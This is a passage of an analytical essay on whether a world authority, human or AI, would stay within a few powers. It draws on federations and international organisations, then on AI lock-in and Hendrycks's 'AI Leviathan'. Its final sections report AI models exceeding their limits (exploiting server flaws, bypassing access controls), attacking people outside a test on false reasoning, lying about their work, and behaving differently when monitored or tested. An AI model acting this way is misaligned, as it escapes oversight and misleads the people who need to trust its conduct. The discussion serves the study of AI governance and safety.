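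The power to settle disputes was broader still. A World Equity Tribunal of fifteen people, elected for life, would recommend solutions to political disputes that no court could decide on legal grounds. If four-fifths of the Assembly agreed, the solution would bind the parties, and in the worst case the peace force could impose it. Clark and Sohn's example was the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Settling it means deciding where borders run, who may live where and who controls the holy places, so a body with a general duty to settle dangerous disputes can end up ruling on almost anything people fight about.

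One of the earliest reviewers thought the power over weapons was already too much. Lehman (1958), in *World Peace Through World Law, by G. Clark and L. B. Sohn*, pointed out that a country that signs an ordinary treaty can still reject its obligations when its interests change, whereas total submission on armaments would amount to "the destruction of the state itself". Lehman meant this as an objection to disarmament, but it is also a reason to doubt that the list of powers would limit the Assembly, because the disarmed members would be as helpless as those of Höffe's republic if the Assembly ignored the list.

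Baratta notes that Clark and Sohn made the charter easier to amend "so that its powers could grow". That was sensible, because a charter that nobody can change may fail when circumstances change. But it means the authority would stay minimal only as long as enough of its members wanted it to.

Some sympathetic readers of the Chicago committee's plan soon stopped wanting a world authority to keep to a few powers. Elisabeth Mann Borgese, who had worked for the committee and whose husband was one of its main drafters, reread the plan about fifteen years later. In *A First Step*, she praised its foresight but called the line between powers to prevent war and wider economic and social powers "untenable". She argued that guerrilla fighting had mixed international wars with civil ones, so an authority could not prevent war while staying out of countries' internal affairs. Pollution and the oceans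 also needed common rules. The American Congress had stopped work on a supersonic airliner to protect the environment, but this would achieve little while Britain, France and the Soviet Union went on building theirs.

The 2020 update also expanded the plan. Its standing force would number between 600,000, the old maximum, and 1.2 million. It adds a duty to protect minorities from genocide and mass atrocities. In both cases the plan's admirers, who had no power to gain, concluded that the old limits no longer suited the purpose. Officials of a real authority would face the same arguments and would also have jobs and budgets at stake.

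### Emergencies

The updated plan shows how an emergency can remove a limit. It caps the standing force at 1.2 million and the reserve at 2.4 million. If the Assembly declares an "extreme emergency", it may exceed both caps and direct member nations to help find the extra troops. The exception is reasonable, because an aggressor might be stronger than expected. But the Assembly itself decides when an emergency exists, so it can exceed the caps whenever it thinks it needs more troops.

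The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows during emergencies such as wars and depressions, and shrinks afterwards, but not to its former size. In 1943, for example, the United States began to make employers deduct income tax from wages because it needed money for the war quickly, and it still makes them do so.

International organisations have behaved in a similar way, though less consistently. Christian Kreuder-Sonnen's *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019) compares cases from the UN Security Council, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Union. Some emergency powers became normal, and governments or courts cut others back. Kreuder-Sonnen thinks the result depended largely on who argued more convincingly about whether the powers were proportionate to the danger, the organisation or its critics.

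During the SARS epidemic of 2003, the WHO advised travellers to avoid places such as Hong Kong and Toronto, although no treaty clearly authorised it to do so. Two years later its members wrote a similar power into its rules, which now let the director-general declare an international health emergency and recommend what countries should do. The recommendations are not binding, so this was a modest gain, but the members approved it after the WHO had exceeded its powers.

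After the attacks of September 2001, the Security Council greatly extended a list of suspected terrorist financiers whose money every country had to freeze. People on the list had no hearing and could not appeal to a court. One of them, the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi, sued in Europe, and in 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the regulation that applied the freeze to him. The Council then had to retreat, and it appointed an ombudsperson to review such cases. This check came from a court that belonged to a different organisation and did not consider itself bound to defer to the Council, so a world authority with the only final court would not face one like it.

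### Money

The United Nations shows how members can restrain an authority by withholding money. In the 1960s the Soviet Union withheld dues because it disliked the peacekeeping mission in the Congo. When other members proposed to take away its vote, it threatened to leave, and they gave in. The United States has also withheld dues, and Lopez-Claros and colleagues report that it extracted promises that the UN would not create a standing army or even discuss international taxes. A standing army and international taxes were two of the main things Clark and Sohn wanted.

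Member states' control over the UN's money has kept its central institutions small, but it has not always kept their work narrow. In 2016 the UN Secretariat's regular budget was about $2.5 billion. Governments gave more than ten times as much in voluntary contributions for projects they had chosen, and these contributions had grown by about three-quarters since 2005. Peacekeeping rose from 6 percent of compulsory dues in 1971 to 59 percent in 2016. The UN took on more tasks because its richer members wanted it to, and it did not become much more independent of them.

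The reverse happened in Australia. Its 1901 constitution gave the federal parliament a list of powers, and both the states and the federal government could tax incomes. In 1942, during the war, the federal government raised its own income tax so high that the states could not realistically add theirs, and it offered grants to states that stopped taxing incomes. The High Court allowed this. The states never went back to taxing incomes, and they have depended heavily on federal grants ever since. The federal government can attach conditions to these grants and so influence schools and hospitals, even though the constitution leaves most decisions about them to the states.

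A fixed ceiling on revenue can help keep an authority to its powers. The members of the European Union have capped its income since 1988, and by 2020 the cap was 1.2 percent of their combined national income. During the pandemic they raised it to 1.4 percent, partly because Britain's departure had made the total smaller. They added another 0.6 points until the Union repays the money it borrowed for the recovery, which may take until 2058. The cap had held for three decades, and raising it required every member's approval, but they all agreed because of the emergency.

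### Courts and rights

The court that interprets a list of powers usually belongs to the central authority. The American Constitution does not mention banks, but in 1819 the Supreme Court held that Congress could create one because a bank was a useful means of exercising its listed powers. In 1942 the Court applied Congress's power to regulate commerce between the states to Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer who had grown more wheat than his federal quota allowed. Filburn used much of his wheat on his own farm, but the Court reasoned that if many farmers did the same, they would buy less wheat, and this would affect the national price. The same reasoning would bring almost any activity under the power over commerce.

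The meaning of "threats to the peace", the phrase on which most of the Security Council's binding powers depend, has expanded in much the same way. In 1945 governments mainly had in mind one country attacking another. The Council has since applied the phrase to famine and fighting inside Somalia and to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In 1993 it used its powers to set up a criminal court for the former Yugoslavia. A defendant, Duško Tadić, objected that the Council had no right to create courts. The court's own judges heard his objection and rejected it.

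Judges sometimes rule against the central authority. In 2000 the European Court of Justice struck down a European Union ban on tobacco advertising because the Union's power to regulate its market did not cover such a broad ban. The Union then passed a narrower ban, which the court upheld.

Governments can also stretch a treaty without help from judges. The 1957 treaty that founded the European Economic Community was mainly about a common market and contained no power to protect the environment. But one clause let governments act unanimously when the treaty's aims required a power it didn't provide, and in 1979 they used this clause to protect wild birds. The treaty gained an explicit power over the environment in 1987. Each government could have vetoed the birds directive, so none of them was forced to accept this growth. They wanted a common rule and found it easier to stretch the old treaty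 than to write a new one.

The demand for equal rights is different because it often comes from people mistreated by their own governments. The American Bill of Rights originally restrained only the federal government. After the Civil War, the Fourteenth Amendment promised everyone equal protection of the laws, and federal courts gradually used it to overrule the states on schools, policing, voting and marriage. Few people would now want to undo all of this, since it ended legal segregation.

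A world authority would face the same pressure. According to Lopez-Claros and colleagues, the drafters of the UN Charter kept internal disputes out of its system for settling conflicts because most governments did not want outsiders to interfere. Yet 47 of the 49 armed conflicts active in 2016 were inside countries. An authority that stopped only wars between countries would have had a duty to act in two of them and to stay out of the other 47. Many people would find this intolerable, more or less as the Chicago committee predicted.

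### What researchers have measured

These examples could be unrepresentative, because cases in which nothing happened are less memorable. Two large projects have tried to count more systematically.

In a study published in *Publius* in 2019, Paolo Dardanelli, John Kincaid and colleagues examined six federations: Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States. Specialists on each country used a seven-point scale to score how free its states, provinces or cantons were to make laws and to administer them in 22 policy fields, and how much control they had over their own finances. They scored each federation at roughly ten-year intervals from its founding.

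Centralisation was the main trend among the federations, and Canada was the exception. Federations centralised mostly in law-making and much less in finance. A good deal of this happened before and after the world wars and the growth of welfare states in the middle of the twentieth century. Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues found no single cause that explained why some federations centralised more than others, and concluded that several causes had combined.

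The finding about law-making points to a weakness in Clark and Sohn's ceiling on revenue. The ceiling would limit the size of an army quite well, but it would do much less to limit the number of rules, because a government can forbid something, or require others to do it, without spending much of its own money. The European Union, an extreme case, regulates chemicals, food, competition and privacy on a budget of about 1 percent of its members' income.

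Difficult amendment procedures seem to limit the growth of an authority's powers less than one would expect. Australians have voted on 45 proposed amendments to their constitution and approved only eight. They rejected several that would have given the federal parliament more power, but the country centralised anyway, through court judgments and grants.

The scores depend on expert judgement, and six federations are too few for firm conclusions about causes. None of the six began with anything like a single rule to enforce. They all had armies, taxes and elected parliaments from early on, and voters expect a parliament to do things. The project measured how much the members could decide, which is not a measure of tyranny. Australia has centralised a great deal and is still one of the freest countries in the world. The findings therefore count mainly against the claim that a world authority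 with similar institutions would stay narrow, and don't show that it would become a despotism.

International organisations are a better comparison for an authority with a single task. In *Measuring International Authority* (2017) and later work, Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and colleagues tracked which of 25 policy areas each of 76 organisations dealt with from 1950 to 2010. The organisations they class as general-purpose, such as the European Union or the African Union, took on many new areas over those sixty years, while the task-specific ones, such as the WHO, added few.

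In *A Theory of International Organization* (2019), Hooghe, Tobias Lenz and Marks attribute the difference to how the organisations began. Governments that feel they belong to a community are willing to sign an open-ended treaty and fill in the details later. Governments with less in common prefer a treaty that specifies a particular problem. If this is right, a nuclear-ban authority has a fairly good chance of staying narrow, because its members would include Iran, Israel and North Korea, which would be unlikely to sign anything open-ended.

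However, counting the policy areas an authority covers can miss growth in its powers within an area. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) deals mainly with money and finance, as it did in 1950. But when it lent to Indonesia during the financial crisis of the late 1990s, its conditions included abolishing a monopoly on cloves that belonged to one of the president's sons. The IMF's formal scope had hardly changed, but it was now setting terms for a country's domestic trade in cloves. Similarly, nuclear inspectors gained much wider access after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, though they still had only one rule to enforce.

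A larger problem with applying these results to a world authority is that none of the 76 organisations had an army that could defeat its members, and almost none could raise money without their cooperation. The armed nuclear-ban authority would have a remit as narrow as a postal union's but an army at least as strong as a federation's, and neither project includes a case like that. Clark and Sohn's United Nations would have had an army, secure revenue, courts and a directly elected parliament, so its history would probably have been closer to Australia's than to the WHO's.

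### Why some authorities stayed limited

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the closest real counterpart to the nuclear-ban inspectorate. It has enforced a ban on one kind of weapon since 1997, has 193 members and employs about 500 people. By 2023 it had verified the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared. It has not tried to regulate other weapons.

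The OPCW's powers have grown once in an important way. After a series of chemical attacks in Syria, its inspectors could say that someone had used sarin or chlorine, but usually not who. A separate UN investigation could name the culprits until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The next year, over Russia's strong objections, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name them itself. The new power still concerned chemical weapons and only allowed the OPCW to publish its findings, so the organisation remained minimal in both scope and capacity.

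Organisations like this depend on their members for nearly everything, and the members can leave. In 2018 the United States announced that it would withdraw from the Universal Postal Union, which has coordinated international mail since 1874, because the Union's rates made it cheap to send parcels from China. The following year the members agreed to let countries with a lot of incoming mail set their own rates, and the United States stayed. The WHO gained powers after SARS, but in January 2025 the United States, then its largest funder, gave notice that it would leave.

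The most telling case is probably the International Seabed Authority, which the Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 created to control mining beneath the high seas. Mann Borgese had high hopes for it. She had wanted a constitution for the oceans that would become a model for a constitution for the world, and had noted that Sohn was helping to draft the American proposal. The Authority was to run its own mining company, limit production and make private companies share their technology. The United States refused to sign the Convention, and most other rich countries stayed out too. In 1994 governments removed the limits on production and the compulsory sharing of technology, and many of the rich countries then joined. The Authority lost these powers before it could use them, because it could do little without the countries that had the money and equipment for mining.

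The possibility of exit may also have helped to restrain Canada's federal government. Canada's founders wanted a strong centre after watching the American union break up in 1861, and they gave the federal government the power to cancel any provincial law, a power it last used in 1943. In 1995 Quebec voted against independence by 50.6 to 49.4 percent, and a federal government that takes powers from the provinces has to consider how the next vote might go. An outside court, like the one that helped Kadi, also restrained the federal government. Until 1949 Canada's final court of appeal was a committee of judges in London, which often sided with the provinces.

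The record gives a good deal of support to the idea that authorities stay limited because there are outsiders and members can leave. A world authority enforcing a nuclear ban would have neither of these checks to keep it limited.

Switzerland is the best evidence that exit is not essential. The cantons have no right to secede, and in 1847 the confederation's army defeated seven cantons that had formed a separate league. The cantons have since lost much of their freedom to make laws, but have kept more control over administration and money than the members of most federations. One reason is that the federal government cannot add to its constitutional powers unless a majority of voters and a majority of cantons approve in a referendum.

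Its income tax, which works in a similar way, began as an emergency measure in the world wars. The constitution caps the top rate for individuals at 11.5 percent and lets the government collect the tax only for a limited period. In 2018, 84 percent of voters extended that period to 2035. As one would expect, the emergency tax has lasted, and voters have never let it lapse. But the time limit has also worked as expected, because the federal government has to keep asking for renewal, and the cantons still collect a large share of what people pay.

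A world authority could copy the Swiss arrangement, with its powers expiring every fifteen years unless most of the world's people, in most countries, renewed them. But the Swiss government cannot ignore a lost referendum, because the cantons run the police and most of the administration, and Swiss soldiers keep their rifles at home. If the members of a world authority had disarmed, they would be much less able to make it obey a vote.

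*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* points out that a world government could not use foreign threats to justify heavy taxes or conscription. Losing outside rivals would therefore remove one cause of growth as well as one restraint on it. The federal governments of Switzerland and Australia both expanded their income taxes in wartime, which fits this argument. But foreign threats explain only part of the growth. Federations also centralised in peacetime, and the emergencies that enlarged international organisations were mostly epidemics, terrorism and financial crises, which a world authority would still face.

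If the authority had no rivals and its members could not leave, their most practical way to restrain it would be to withhold money. This has worked repeatedly at the United Nations, often for bad reasons, which is why Lopez-Claros and colleagues want to replace the present system. They recommend automatic contributions, as in the European Union, so that no government can withhold funds because of its domestic politics. For an organisation as weak as the present UN, this may well be an improvement. But an authority with the world's only army and an automatic income would have very little reason to listen when its members said it had gone too far.

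## Could an AI authority keep to the few rules it began with?

Governments have kept many international organisations narrow by withholding money or threatening to leave. Neither would work on an AI that ran its own power stations and robots. Whether it stayed minimal would depend mostly on the goals its designers gave it. Some writers think designers could fix a machine's goals much more firmly than founders can fix a parliament's.

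### Why a machine's goals might last

Human institutions drift from their original rules partly because their staff change. Judges retire, and their successors interpret the same rules differently. An AI would not have to retire, and it would not necessarily share officials' interest in running bigger departments.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can, would make *lock-in* possible. Lock-in means fixing an institution or a set of values so firmly that later generations cannot change it. They think an institution run by AGI could spend millions, perhaps trillions, of years pursuing almost any goal its founders chose.

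Part of the argument is that computers can copy information exactly. Suppose an authority keeps five copies of its goals in different places, compares them every year, and repairs any copy that differs from the majority. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of damage in a year, the chance that three or more are damaged in the same year is about 1 in 100,000. With nine copies, the chance that most are damaged is about 1 in 80 million. This protects against accidental damage, but not against a mistake in the original, which every copy would share.

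An AI that learns from experience might drift even if its stored goals did not change. The institution could reload the original version from time to time and have it check the current version's decisions. Later judges must interpret the words of a human constitution, but an AI could also store the founders' understanding of the words and apply it to cases the founders never thought of. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* outlines how decision-makers might begin. They would align an AGI to understand a constitution and have the goal of enforcing it, and then give it the power to do so.

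Such an AI might also make promises between countries last. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that agreements to share power after the arrival of AGI are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. While nobody knows which country will lead, each has a reason to accept limits on the winner. The United States and China might, for example, build an AI whose only task was to stop either from attacking the other. Each could keep a copy of the original to check that the other had not altered it. They could also write the AI's limits into its goals, so that it would enforce only the agreed rules. An authority that nobody can overrule needs some form of lock-in to stay minimal, although people usually discuss lock-in as a danger.

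Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that this kind of stability is feasible, and they assume that people will know how to give an AI the goals they intend. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he called this one of the weakest points in his case and his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". But a minimal authority could be worth having even if it lasted only fifty years.

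A more serious problem is that the amount of government a goal requires can change even if the goal doesn't. A computer can store "prevent suffering" as accurately as "prevent nuclear war", but an AI that faithfully tried to prevent suffering would always have more to regulate. Even a much narrower goal can require more rules as the world changes.

### How a fixed goal can demand more power

An AI with no ambition would still have a reason to stay supreme, because it could not enforce its rule if a rival defeated it. It might therefore hold back its rivals' research, especially, as Bostrom notes, in the technologies that matter most to its security. In practice, an AI that enforced a nuclear ban would have a second rule, that nobody may become able to defeat it. How much this rule covered would depend on how much warning the AI had. If building a rival took ten years and several large factories,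 the AI could watch the factories, but if a small team could build a rival in a month, the AI would have to control research.

Designers could try to avoid this by making the AI accept a lawful order to shut down. The AI would then need to tell a lawful order from a forged one. If the order had to come from a world referendum, the AI would have a reason to check whether the vote was fair, and so to supervise elections.

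Competition might also shape the AI before it took power. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that companies and armies will choose the AIs that get the best results. An AI that must only avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it will often do better. Hendrycks therefore expects successful AIs to be deceptive and to gather power. Much of this pressure would end once an AI became the supreme authority, because it would have no outside competitors. But if it gained that position by winning a race, the 	race would already have influenced its character.

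An AI governing the whole world would not necessarily act as one unit. It would probably delegate work to many other AIs, and Hendrycks points out that agents given parts of a task often work against the overall goal. In 2010 the US Department of Agriculture was urging Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration was urging them to eat less saturated fat. An AI responsible for inspecting laboratories might compete with others for computing power, and might get more of it by reporting more laboratories as suspicious. The authority could then develop some of the habits of a bureaucracy, even without staff motivated by pay.

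The rules can expand more easily if they are worded broadly. If the rule is that nobody may harm anybody else, the AI must decide whether harm includes air pollution, an unsafe car, or a lie that ruins somebody's career. The AI could settle some of these cases by consulting the founders' stored understanding. In others, the founders would have disagreed or had no view, so the AI would in effect be making new law.

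A narrow rule can create a different problem if it protects people who are doing something terrible. In January 1979 the Vietnamese army overthrew the Khmer Rouge, who had caused the deaths of well over a million Cambodians. Vietnam acted mainly for its own security, but the invasion ended the killing. An AI that enforced a ban on war between countries would have had to protect the Khmer Rouge from Vietnam. Cambodians could reasonably have said that the AI was helping to kill them, and that it should either stop the massacres or let somebody else stop them.

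An AI whose only goal was to enforce the ban would ignore mass murder that didn't violate it, and few people would want to give supreme power to such a machine. An AI with some concern for people would be safer to live under, but it would also have a reason to intervene where the ban didn't apply, so it would be less likely to stay minimal.

A possible compromise is to add a rule that anyone may leave their community. This would have saved many Cambodians. But it would be of little use to a child, to somebody with no money, or to somebody who had grown up believing that the outside world was hell. To make the right usable, the authority might have to tell people about other places, interview them in private, and find them somewhere to live.

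So far this section has assumed that the AI acts on its own goals. If it instead took orders from a council or a company, the people in charge might have the ambition that the AI lacked. They could also expand its task quickly, because they might only have to change its software. A human agency would have to recruit and train thousands of new officials, some of whom might object.

### One rule and twenty years of invention

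Suppose an AI authority begins with a single rule, that no one may build a weapon able to kill a million people. The rule sounds narrow, and it does not ban rifles, tanks or most bombs. The inventions in the table are imaginary, but they all extend things that people already make or study.

| Year | Invention | What the AI must decide | What it must watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; nuclear warheads already exist | Whether to count a bomb that could kill a million people in Mumbai but not in rural Mongolia | Uranium and plutonium plants |
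| 4 | A desktop machine that makes DNA for vaccines, or for viruses | Whether a medical tool is a weapon | Everyone who makes or buys the machines |
| 8 | Drones that can each kill one person, from a factory that makes 50,000 a week | Whether a million small weapons with one owner count as one weapon | Drone factories, and who owns how many drones |
| 12 | Software that can design a lethal virus | Whether software is a weapon, and whether copying it is building it | Large computers |
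| 16 | Spacecraft that can push asteroids away from Earth, or towards it | Whether to allow a defence that somebody could misuse | Every launch |
| 20 | A way to make the virus with kitchen equipment | Whether publishing the method is part of building the weapon | Potentially everyone |

By year 20, the AI is making decisions about medicine, software, space travel and publishing, and may have to watch people in their kitchens. Nobody has amended the rule, the AI has not sought power for its own sake, and each decision rests on a defensible reading of the original words.

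The AI could read the rule more strictly and ban only devices that somebody designed for killing. It would then have to ignore the DNA machines, the virus software and the asteroid craft. A group could legally collect everything it needed to kill a million people and wait until the last moment to assemble it. Consulting the founders would not help keep the rule narrow, because they wanted to prevent mass killing and would probably have preferred the broader reading. An AI that preserved their intentions perfectly might expand its powers faster than one that followed the rule literally.

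New technology could also reduce what the authority had to do. If countries could make a vaccine within days and had good air filters in most buildings, a virus might no longer be able to kill a million people. The rule as written would then require the AI to stop regulating the DNA machines, which is an advantage of a rule with a threshold. But somebody would have to judge whether the defences were good enough, and lifting the restrictions too early could do far more harm than keeping them too long. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths amounts to 100 expected deaths. An AI that took such figures seriously would keep many restrictions as a precaution.

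Twenty years may also be a generous estimate. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI that can replace human researchers will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the ordinary speed, the new inventions would arrive about five months apart. They note that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at that speed, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People who wanted to debate each new interpretation of the weapon rule would have very little time and might leave the decisions to the AI.

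### Should anyone be able to change the rules?

A fixed list of named weapons would avoid most of this growth. An AI that enforced only a ban on nuclear warheads would have no reason to inspect a drone factory unless it saw the drones as a threat to itself. But fixed lists go out of date. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres and let the wind carry it, and Germany's defenders argued that this was legal because nobody had fired a projectile.

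Fixed rules also preserve moral mistakes. The American Constitution of 1787 prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred amendments to that clause until then. If the drafters had left out the date and a machine had enforced the clause without exception, importing slaves might still be legal.

People living under a bad constitution can usually reinterpret it, ignore it or, as a last resort, overthrow it. They could do none of these things if an AI enforced the founders' meaning and could defeat everyone. The qualities that would keep the AI from adding rules would therefore also make its mistakes much harder to correct.

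If people can amend the list of rules, it can grow after every scare. Copying the AI's goals exactly would not prevent this, because the AI would enforce the new rules as faithfully as the old ones. The copying would preserve the amendment procedure, so the authority's size would depend on who could use that procedure and how easily.

The founders might make rules harder to add than to remove, for example by requiring 80 percent of a world assembly to add a rule and only 50 percent to repeal one. But some rules limit the authority itself. Repealing a rule that bars the AI from reading private messages would make the AI more powerful, so limits of this kind would have to be the hardest to remove. Somebody would also have to decide what counted as a new rule. Permission to search laboratories could be a new rule, or only a means of enforcing an existing one.

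Expiry dates are another partial answer. They remove bad rules without a repeal vote, but they remove good ones too. At The Hague in 1899, governments also agreed not to drop explosives from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature", but only for five years. Several great powers declined to renew the ban in 1907, and in 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya.

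An expiry date for the whole authority would be even riskier, because nobody would enforce the weapon rule once the mandate ran out. Voters who feared this would probably renew the mandate every time, even if they disliked the authority. Having the rules expire one at a time would be better, because people could reject a bad rule without losing the rest.

A third idea is to separate the power to amend the rules from the power to enforce them. A human assembly could write the rules, the AI could enforce them, and a different AI could interpret them. The enforcer could not then widen its own task by reading "weapon" broadly. This would guard well against an AI that exaggerates its mandate, but less well against an ambitious assembly. Few members of the assembly could check the enforcer's warnings about new inventions, because of the gap in ability that Rost describes. They would need independent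 advisers, possibly other AIs, with access to the same evidence.

### The AI Leviathan

Hendrycks makes a broader proposal, in which AIs check one another. He borrows the name "Leviathan" from Thomas Hobbes, who used it for a sovereign that people give their power to in return for protection. Hendrycks's Leviathan would consist of many AIs with different goals, working with humans. They would act together against any AI that tried to dominate the rest, as people unite against a would-be dictator.

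How well the AIs kept to their one shared, narrow task would depend on their voting rule. If every AI had a veto, adding a task would require unanimous consent, so the list would grow slowly, but a single AI could block action against a cheat. If a majority could act, the group could deal with cheats more easily, but it could also add to its own tasks, or declare that an AI that obeyed humans was the one trying to dominate.

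The rest of the group must also be stronger than any one member. Hendrycks warns that power is often very unequal and that a Leviathan would be useless if one AI outweighed all the others combined. Suppose that, of ten AIs, the second is half as powerful as the first, the third a third as powerful, and so on. The first then has 34 percent of the total power, and the others together can stop it. If instead the second has a quarter of the first one's power, the third a ninth, and so on, the first has 65 percent, and the others can't stop it even together.

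Because the AIs might also collude against people, Hendrycks says a Leviathan must not be fully independent of humans. He compares the relationship to the one between corals and the algae inside them, which supply food in return for shelter, but humans may have little to offer very advanced AIs. Engineers might design AIs that could not work properly unless people were doing well, though Hendrycks thinks AIs could eventually evolve a way around this. He still finds it plausible that a group of AIs with differing goals would be less risky than one powerful AI. That seems right for a minimal authority as long as the AIs differ, because copies of the same system would all misread a rule in the same way.

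### How well do present systems keep to limits?

No existing AI has anything like the power of a world authority, but developers and governments study whether AI systems stay within the limits people set for them. In 2026 they found that the systems often exceeded those limits.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models exceeded their limits on real websites and servers. In some cases they exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form when they should not have. In others they got around a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on their own browsing tool. The company considered the effects minimal. It has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says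 Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

These do not look like attempts to seize power. Anthropic also examined more serious incidents, in which its models attacked real computer systems during security exercises. It found that the models kept trying to complete the assigned exercise throughout, though some tried to stop the task. This is reassuring about the models' ambitions, but a minimal AI authority could exceed its limits in much the same way. An AI that enforces one rule about weapons might keep that goal for a century and still treat privacy laws, national borders and its own charter as obstacles.

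The AI would also have to judge honestly whether its mandate covered a case. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which a Claude model tried to attack people unconnected to the test it was taking. When they recreated the situation, the model often concluded that the people were only simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An authority that reasoned like this could find a justification for almost any extension of its powers. The researchers saw similar results in models from other companies, which is a problem for an AI Leviathan because AIs from different makers may share the same faults.

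Tests might not reveal such faults in advance. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), concludes that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI systems will behave as intended. In the technical report on the same work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技.

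Other evidence supports this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave a Claude model a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the company's own audits of a closely related model. The auditors linked the model's awareness of being in a test to a choice it made in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how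 much.

Hendrycks had warned of this in 2023, citing Volkswagen, which sold cars with software that reduced their emissions only during official tests. Founders who tested a candidate for years might learn mainly how it behaved when it thought it was being tested.

This evidence comes from present systems and has clear limits. Many of the incidents took place in artificial exercises, in some of which the model was told to attack computers, and Anthropic thinks the worst behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Newer models are better in some respects. On peralice's wider set of tests, the new model cheated about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model, though it sometimes lied about what its solutions did. Anyone who built an AI authority would presumably have better methods than developers have today, and might be able to examine its goals directly instead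 of inferring them from its behaviour.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that people will have learned to give AI the goals they intend. The findings therefore do not refute their argument, but they show that nobody can safely make that assumption yet. Until people can check an AI's goals, copying those goals exactly would preserve a hidden fault as reliably as a good rule. A long trial with limited powers would provide better evidence than a laboratory test, but no trial could reproduce the situation that matters most, in which the AI is supreme and nobody can take its power back.
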